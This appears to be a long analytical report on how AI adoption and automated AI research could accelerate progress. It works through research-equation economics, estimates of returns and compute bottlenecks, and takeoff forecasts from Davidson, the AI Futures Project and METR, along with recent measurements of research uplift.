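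Job cuts seem more closely linked to firms reorganising around AI than to individual workers using it. In the Census working paper, firms that had put AI into many business functions, or had invested in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report cutting jobs because of AI. After controlling for these factors, the paper found no significant link between workers' own use of AI and job cuts. If this pattern holds, AI's effect on employment is small partly because few firms have reorganised.

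The clearest signs of harm are among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025, using payroll records, that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Soto and colleagues cite evidence that firms are hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing staff. Carollo and colleagues agree that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, but find its overall effect on the labour market small and mixed.

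### Slower than hybrid corn, faster than electric motors

The logistic curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn can put these figures on a common scale. The table shows each curve's speed, b, calculated from the first and last figures with an assumed ceiling of 100%.

| Measure | Period | Change | b | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa corn land under hybrids | 1935–1940 | 6% to 90% | 1.0 | 4 |
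| American firms using AI | November 2025–October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | 0.50 | 9 |
| American workers using generative AI at work | November 2024–May 2026 | 31% to 45% | 0.40 | 11 |
| American work hours involving generative AI | Late 2024–spring 2026 | 4.1% to 6.3% | 0.30 | 15 |
| Factory drive power that was electric | 1899–1929 | 5% to 80% | 0.14 | 30 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both measure how much of the work a technology does rather than how many people have tried it. By that measure, generative AI is spreading about twice as fast as electric power did in factories. But the estimate is based on only eighteen months of data, and the ceiling for work hours must be below 100%, since AI can't help much with some tasks, such as cleaning a hotel room. If the ceiling is 50%, going from 10% to 90% of it would take about 14 years.

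Generative AI spread this quickly partly because the internet and billions of phones were already in place, so robots and other products that need new equipment will probably spread more slowly. The figures also describe AI that usually needs a person to give it work and check the results, which limits how many hours it can usefully work. Better models could speed up adoption and raise that limit. No developer yet sells a drop-in remote worker, meaning an AI that a firm could use like a remote employee, so these rates can't show how quickly firms would adopt one.

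## How AI could speed up AI research

How soon a drop-in remote worker arrives depends on the pace of AI research, and AI now does part of that research. If each improvement in AI lets it do more and better research, progress could accelerate even with no more people or chips. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Economists have since modeled Good's argument mathematically, and in the simplest models the outcome depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find.

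### A loop that earlier technologies had only weakly

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that most technologies help people improve them. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers design new computer chips with software that runs on existing ones. But people still did most of the inventing, and better steam engines did not increase the number of engineers.

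Making an AI more efficient adds researchers, because its developer can run more copies on the same chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI did all AI research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

AI already does part of the work of AI research. According to figures collected by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Research has not sped up in proportion. If coding took 40% of researchers' time and AI made it instantaneous, research would go only 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60% of the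 work would remain. GPT-6 also still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains are still too small to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, even though the stock of chips stays fixed. Researchers focus on software because a developer can use a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years to design and manufacture.

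Researchers measure software efficiency by how much computation a model needs to reach a given standard. If this year's algorithms need a third as much training computation as last year's to get the same score, software efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by software efficiency, so a developer that doubled its training computation and tripled its software efficiency would have six times the effective compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* attributes half of recent AI progress to more computing and half to better software. If computing hardware stayed fixed, progress could continue only through better software.

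### The research equation

Most models of the loop adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain technological progress:

dS/dt = a · S^(1−β) · R^λ

S is software efficiency, and dS/dt is the speed at which it rises. R is research effort, which we can think of as the number of equally able researchers, and a is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

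Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

growth rate of S = a · R^λ ÷ S^β

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose AI does all of it and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R equals S times some constant k. The growth rate becomes

growth rate of S = a · k^λ · S^(λ−β)

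If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as S rises, so progress accelerates. Economists usually state the condition as r > 1, where r = λ ÷ β is the returns to research effort. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

To see why r = 1 is the dividing line, suppose software efficiency has just doubled, which doubles the number of AI researchers. Ideas are now harder to find, so keeping the same growth rate takes 2^(1/r) times as much research effort. If r is 1.5, that is 1.59 times as much, so doubling the researchers is more than enough and growth speeds up. If r is 0.8, it is 2.38 times as much, so doubling them isn't enough and growth slows.

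Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ at 1, the factor is about 0.79 if r is 1.5 and about 1.19 if r is 0.8. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| Doublings completed | Software efficiency (start = 1) | Months needed if r = 1.5 | Months needed if r = 1 | Months needed if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
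| 5 | 32 | 20 | 30 | 44 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 26 | 60 | 148 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 29 | 120 | 983 |

When r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.794 times as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take no more than 1 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 4.8, times as long as the first. In the idealised model, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 29 months. When r is 0.8, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The tenth comes after more than twelve years and the twentieth after more than eighty.

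The value of r determines only whether progress keeps accelerating once AI does all the research. Full automation would also give research a large one-off boost by adding millions of AI researchers to the thousands of people now doing the work, which would shorten the first doubling whatever the value of r.

### Why progress would stop short of infinity

Software on a fixed stock of chips can't improve forever, because a chip performs a limited number of operations a second and even the best possible program needs some minimum number of them. As programs approach that minimum, improvements become harder to find and r falls below 1.

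Progress could also stall earlier. Ord points out that the best possible neural network might be far less capable than some other kind of program running on the same chips. AI might also lack training data about things people haven't written down. He expects an accelerating rise that later levels off, much like the logistic curve for hybrid corn, although a software explosion would start with faster-than-exponential growth.

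Any limit on software efficiency could still be very far away. Forethought assumes efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 powers of ten before reaching it. The lower figure is a million-fold improvement, or about twenty doublings, which would take less than two and a half years in the table's r = 1.5 case.

### What past research suggests about r

The best-known estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If software efficiency grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that

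r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published each year to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared it with existing estimates of how fast software had improved in each field, using a statistical method that gives a range of plausible values for r.

The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% intervals were wide, at 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the language-model interval was entirely above 1.

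Chan and colleagues used the averages across the three fields, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. Each doubling then takes 2^(−0.39), or 76%, as long as the last. They set the first at 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for the efficiency of training. The pace of progress rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

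So after about a year and a half, AI would make as much progress in five weeks as it now makes in a year.

That timing assumes that λ is 1.40, which is doubtful. Doubling the number of researchers would then make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though they would presumably duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill consider such values unrealistic, but hope that the ratio r is more reliable than either exponent alone. If we keep the same r but reduce λ to 1, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

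Estimates of the ratio, r, could also be too high or too low. Papers on language models don't include all the research that improved them. For example, residual connections, which carry information past some of a network's layers, came from computer vision. Chips also became much more plentiful over the same years, and some software improvements help mainly at large scale. Historical data could therefore overstate r for a period when the number of chips is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. They also count researchers as if enough mediocre ones could replace a brilliant one, so they may miss much of the benefit of AI becoming more intelligent.

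The estimates also measure the computing needed to train a model, while the number of automated researchers depends on the computing needed to run one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) relies mainly on the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, combined with estimates from training. It finds that efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and staff at leading AI companies at 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An earlier estimate of r for computer chess, which has unusually good records, was 0.83. The published figures make r > 1 plausible but do not establish it.

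### Experiments need chips

The calculations so far leave out a second input to AI research, the chips needed to test ideas. A million AI researchers could propose a million new algorithms within hours, but if the number of chips is fixed, most of those algorithms might have to wait to be tested.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labour, written σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, for example by choosing or designing them better. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. Economists often write research effort as

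R = [γ · C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where C is the computing available for experiments, L is the number of researchers and γ is the weight on computing. Set C and L at 1 today and γ at a half. If σ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would raise R from 1 to only 1.98, and an unlimited number would raise it to 2.

The ceiling is much higher if σ is nearer 1. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a version of the formula in which σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about thirtyfold, so a year's progress would take about twelve days.

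Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If computing and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using much more computing per employee. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

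Whitfill and Wu then changed their measure of computing, replacing C with the number of experiments close to the size of the best current models. Researchers may need experiments that large because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The best models kept growing, so each such experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. Although σ can't be negative in the formula, the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

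The two results imply very different futures. The table gives the condition for accelerating progress in each case, including the middle case, σ = 1.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Effect of doubling AI researchers with chips fixed | Condition for acceleration | Does r = 1.9 meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Research effort eventually doubles too | r above 1 | Yes |
| Exactly 1, with a two-thirds weight on computing | Research effort rises 1.26-fold | r above 3 | No |
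| Below 1 | Research effort approaches a ceiling | Ideas get easier to find (β below 0) | No |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible, because it would allow an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers.

Ho and Whitfill used the middle case to correct their own estimates. From OpenAI's 2024 budget, they judged that computing made up about two thirds of research spending, and they used that share as computing's weight. The correction divides every estimate of r by three, which puts them all below 1. They also estimated r from OpenAI's own inputs instead of paper counts. OpenAI's spending on computing had grown about 3.7-fold a year since late 2022 and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency had roughly tripled each year. Those figures put r just under 1 before the correction and at about a third after it.

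Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is strong enough to decide between the cases. They had 27 observations, one for each company in each year with data, and no direct record of how much computing the companies used for research. They assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, so the second estimate depends on an input that never varies in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

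Researchers could also get more out of the same chips. Developers already use much smaller models to predict how large models will perform. If researchers could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many. But a single gain of that kind would only raise the limit on the number of experiments, so AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small ones. More efficient algorithms may not help, because although they reduce the computing power each experiment needs, developers use the same savings to train more advanced models, and then need more advanced experiments to improve them.

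Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. A company that knew the results would have a good idea whether automating its research could set off an intelligence explosion.

### Training runs take months

In the research equation, each improvement also immediately helps produce the next one. In practice, developers have to train a new model before it can do any research, and the largest training runs can take three months or more.

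Ord calls the time for one cycle of the loop the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period, so AI ability can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each generation gains. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, if an AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and this pattern continued, its growth would keep accelerating but its ability would be finite on every future date.

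When r = 1.5, the first four doublings of software efficiency take 6, 4.8, 3.8 and 3 months. If each doubling needs a new model, and training one takes at least three months, then all later doublings take three months each, and twenty doublings take 66 months instead of 29. Software efficiency would still be growing 16-fold a year. Progress would be faster if a new model could bring more than one doubling.

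Developers can avoid some of the wait by training an existing model further instead of starting again, and by training more efficiently, which shortens the run needed to reach a given level of capability. Some loops take only seconds, as when an agent rewrites the program that manages its own tools and notes. But Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same. He thinks the most likely course is acceleration as machines replace people in the loop, then steady exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a levelling off.

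Adding researchers can't remove steps that have to happen in order. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process. The standard equation implies that enough researchers could do it in any length of time, however short, because R^λ has no upper limit.

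Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work, such as software that manages teams of agents, raise that ceiling. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly, an explosion takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation could make research faster without continuing to accelerate it. In his model, r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion, though r below 1 still rules one out.

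AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share every experimental record. But copies of the same model share errors when they check contracts, and they may likewise pursue the same few ideas when they do research. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who often disagreed.

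### Tasks that resist automation

AI might take over most research tasks but leave a few to people. Economists call a task a weak link if it is hard to speed up and limits everything that depends on it. According to the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining bottlenecks limit progress.

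Tadepalli built a model around this problem. Even with unlimited AI labour, research effort could not exceed

human researchers ÷ (1 − share of tasks automated)^(1/(1−τ))

where τ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks, so people concentrate on the remaining 10% and give each one ten times as much effort. If the tasks have to be done in fixed proportions, τ is 0 and research can go at most ten times as fast as it would with people alone. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the ceiling is about 370 times. These are limits that research would approach only if AI labour were nearly free.

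An explosion in this model requires AI to become more efficient at the tasks it already does and to keep taking over the remaining tasks fast enough. Tadepalli estimated the rate of automation from time horizons published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributed 46% of that growth to software. Judging by the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do. If people still did 40% of the work, one doubling would leave them 16% and a second about 6%.

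On these figures, the returns on taking over new tasks are 3.45, well above the 1 that an explosion requires, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The corresponding figure for efficiency is the 1.07 given earlier. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. This share depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Slow efficiency gains were the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

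This suggests that leftover tasks may not be the main obstacle to an explosion. But Tadepalli's model measures a task's difficulty by its length, so it assumes that an AI that can do a day-long task can also do every shorter one. That may not be true of research. An experienced researcher can see in a minute that a result is too good to be true, and an AI that can write code all day might miss it. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments, so its 49% would be lower if they turned out to be a serious bottleneck.

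Training data could limit some abilities more than others. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain current progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers already work around this limit by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. This method suits much of AI research, because a program can measure whether a change makes training faster. It often doesn't suit biology, where checking an answer may require a slow laboratory experiment. AI could therefore become very good at improving AI while progressing much more slowly in medicine.

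### When other research joins the loop

A software intelligence explosion is harder to achieve than one that also involves hardware, because chips stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models the case where chips can improve too. In the model, research in one field makes research in others more productive, so better software can help engineers design better chips, which then run more AI researchers. Automation also raises economic output, and some of the extra income pays for more research.

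Progress accelerates without limit if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Software research could therefore have an r below 1 and still contribute to an explosion, because progress elsewhere would make up the difference. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, the point at which its equations give infinite output.

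Bottlenecks don't overturn this result as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Tadepalli found something similar for AI research alone. The wider loop also most directly addresses the shortage of chips for experiments, since it produces more chips. But it depends on chip factories, power stations and the firms that pay for them, so it would bring back some of the physical delays that a software-only explosion avoids.

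## What takeoff models forecast

Researchers forecast how long a takeoff would last by putting numbers into equations like the one for AI research. They need to know how much computing power companies will buy, how capable an AI must be to take over each part of the research, and how much faster the research would then go. Nobody has measured most of these numbers well, so every model depends heavily on its builders' judgment.

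### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson's model begins with the computation needed to train a general AI, one able to do every cognitive task. His middle estimate was 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020. He guessed that an AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times less effective compute. Takeoff is the time developers take to cross that gap:

years of takeoff = ln 10,000 ÷ ln (yearly growth factor of effective compute)

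If effective compute grows fivefold a year, takeoff lasts 5.7 years. It lasts about three years at 20-fold growth and two years at 100-fold growth. Davidson expected growth during takeoff to exceed fivefold a year and thought it could reach 100-fold.

Growth speeds up in the model because companies spend more on AI as it becomes valuable, and because AI does more of the research on software and chips. Davidson guessed that an AI able to do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks would make AI research at least 1.3 times as fast. In his simulations, automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

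The table gives his probabilities, assuming general AI arrives by 2100. The last column measures the length of takeoff by the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, instead of the share of all cognitive tasks.

| Takeoff lasts less than | Middle estimate of 10^36 operations | Middle estimate of 10^31 operations | Counting only AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
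| 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

Takeoff is faster with the lower requirement because AI reaches the 20% mark sooner, when developers can still expand training quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips. With a high requirement, they would have made much of that increase before takeoff began. Takeoff looks slower when timed by AI research tasks because AI can probably do 20% of those before it can do 20% of all office work, so the measured period starts earlier.

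The 10,000-fold gap is the least certain input. Davidson pointed out that human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. Making a model three times larger, with more training data to match, takes about ten times the computation. If computation grew fivefold a year, a tenfold gap would take 1.4 years to cross. But AI is much better at some tasks than others, so it might do the easiest fifth of human work long before it could do the rest.

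Davidson's model, with its original settings, gave 2040 as the date for general AI. Computing and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that the same model with newer data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

In the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. To get this timeline, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would take to get from one milestone to the next, then divided by how much AI would speed up research. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives a rough example in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, in which a step that would take people alone three years takes three fifths of a year because AI makes research five times as fast. Surveys of researchers informed the speed-up estimates, but Lifland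 calls the estimates of human-only time rougher and considers them the method's biggest weakness.

The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The new model allows for growth in computing and divides research into coding and research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. It has three stages:

- In the coding stage, AI improves until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. The original version dated this by extending the trend in METR's time horizons, with adjustments for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's own help.
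- In the research taste stage, AI goes from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher, which has the taste of the best human researcher and makes all the human ones obsolete.
- In the full automation stage, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or progress stalls for lack of computing.

Research taste matters most to the speed of takeoff. Lifland recalls that in the model, unlimited coding labour would make research only perhaps 15 times as fast, because programmers would still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so if AI's taste becomes five times as good, the same chips produce five times as much useful research.

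Whether taste alone can produce accelerating progress depends on two numbers, M and β. Each tenfold gain in software efficiency requires 10^β times as much accumulated research and, by improving taste, multiplies research effort by 10^M. Progress accelerates if M is larger than β, which is the r > 1 condition with M in place of λ. Each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/M − 1) times as long as the one before.

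In the December 2025 model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so M is only about 0.8 times β. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, which implies M is about twice β. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 45 months in the new median case and 17 months in the old one. But doublings get faster in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in *AI 2027*.

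M is hard to estimate because researchers have published almost no measurements of AI's research taste. The AI Futures Project asks people at AI companies how much more the best researchers get from an experiment than the median researcher does. To estimate how quickly AI would close that gap, it uses how fast AI has gone from poor to excellent human performance at other tasks.

Takeoff can still be fast when taste alone isn't enough, because companies keep adding chips and AI keeps improving at coding. With Lifland's settings, the December model gave a 26% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these estimates to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

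In August 2026, the AI Futures Project slowed the takeoff in its model by counting the time developers need to train each new AI (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead also set a minimum length of six months for a quarter of his simulated takeoffs, in case research has other steps that can't overlap.

Other researchers use these forecasts as inputs. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models AI regulation and sets the length of takeoff at 1.5 years, the AI Futures Project's forecast for the time from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. Gan describes such figures as the Project's judgments, not estimates from data.

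### A forecast from coding uplift

The August update also contains a forecast simple enough to do by hand. Coding uplift is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecast tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes it doubles at regular intervals:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

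Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to rise from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

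| Assumption changed | Doublings needed | Months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
| An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 |

Of the three numbers, the required uplift is the most speculative but matters least. Today's uplift and its growth matter more, and much of the evidence for both comes from asking staff. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time, partly because the later survey followed an unusually strong model and partly because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower.

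If staff always exaggerate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, the doubling time will be right even though the starting point is wrong. If they exaggerate more with each new model, both will be wrong.

### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, has eight. Its two equations are:

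dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C · S))^v)

S is software efficiency, C is computing, L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of research tasks AI can do. The exponents α and ζ measure how much research gains from more labour and more computing. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly f rises after that. As in Tadepalli's model, people concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, so the first equation divides L by 1 − f.

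If v is in the middle of Kwa's range, effective compute has to grow about 500,000-fold for f to rise from 50% to 99%. He assumes that at the start of 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that rate, 500,000-fold growth would take about five years. His simulations start with f between 25% and 50% and slow the growth of computing from 2030. In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research tasks in 2032.

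In this model, going from no automation to 99% makes research only about 2.6 times as fast if the numbers of people and chips stay the same and α is about 0.2, the middle of Kwa's range. Research output still grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most simulations, with computing contributing more than labour.

Kwa's model leaves out time horizons, which makes its dates less sensitive to a doubtful assumption about whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. In the AI Futures Model, changing the single parameter for that assumption could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. Kwa also leaves out research taste as a separate skill and assumes AI never does quite all of the work, so his model can't show how long superintelligence would take to follow. The model is also hard to test on past data, because AI did little AI research before 2025.

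| Model | Main inputs | How it works | Main result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Computation needed for general AI, and for AI that can do 20% of tasks | AI and rising investment speed up research until AI can do every task | 50% chance of a takeoff under three years | Delays in deployment, which he estimated separately |
| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, 2025 | Time people would need for each step, and AI's speed-up | Divides the time by the speed-up | About a year from automated coding to superintelligence | Growth in computing |
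| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Time horizons, computing, staff and research taste | Automates coding, then taste, then improves through AI research alone | 43% chance of superintelligence within three years of Automated Coder, with Lifland's settings | AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy |
| METR's simpler model, 2026 | Computing, staff, software progress and the share of tasks AI can do | More effective compute automates more tasks | 99% of AI research tasks automated in 2032 | Research taste, full automation and the economy |

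### Time horizons

METR has the longest public record of AI agents' progress on research-related tasks. In an update to its method, METR (2026) found that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached a horizon of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks, which METR needed because the latest models could already do almost all the old ones.

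These results are good evidence that AI is improving quickly at software tasks with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about when AI could replace a company's programmers, because nobody knows how long a horizon that would require. Kokotajlo has asked whether a month would be enough or 100 years would be needed. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about nine months, and going to 100 working years takes almost four years. Kokotajlo had in mind tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, not 50%, so reaching either horizon would take longer.

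A model's horizon also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's earlier tasks, horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources, but only a third to half as long on typical tasks inside AI companies. A model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's earlier tasks might therefore manage 200-hour software tasks that are easy to check, but only three- to five-hour tasks of the kind typical inside an AI company.

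METR's newest tests include work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. Research taste is the skill that matters most in the AI Futures Model, and designing an evaluation is closer to it than fixing a program is. The time-horizon trend could therefore overstate progress on that skill. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

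### Developer studies

Experiments give much lower estimates of coding uplift than surveys do. In 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers do about 250 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. A later METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks these figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

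Both experiments are more rigorous than a survey, but they were small, and developers have since released better models than the ones tested. Surveys at AI companies cover newer models, but the 2025 experiment shows that programmers can badly misjudge their own speed. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

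The amount of code written is also an imperfect measure of research speed. Kwa argues that a company whose staff write several times as much code hasn't necessarily sped up its research by as much, because when code takes less effort to write, people write it for ideas they would once have skipped.

### Progress inside Anthropic

METR's staff had unusually close access to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

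The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's score on the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

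Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company was more cautious in its public report in August, which said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

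Another possible measure is the share of work that AI does, such as the 26% of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision in August. That share depends on how the company divides and classifies its work, and it includes work that people still supervise.

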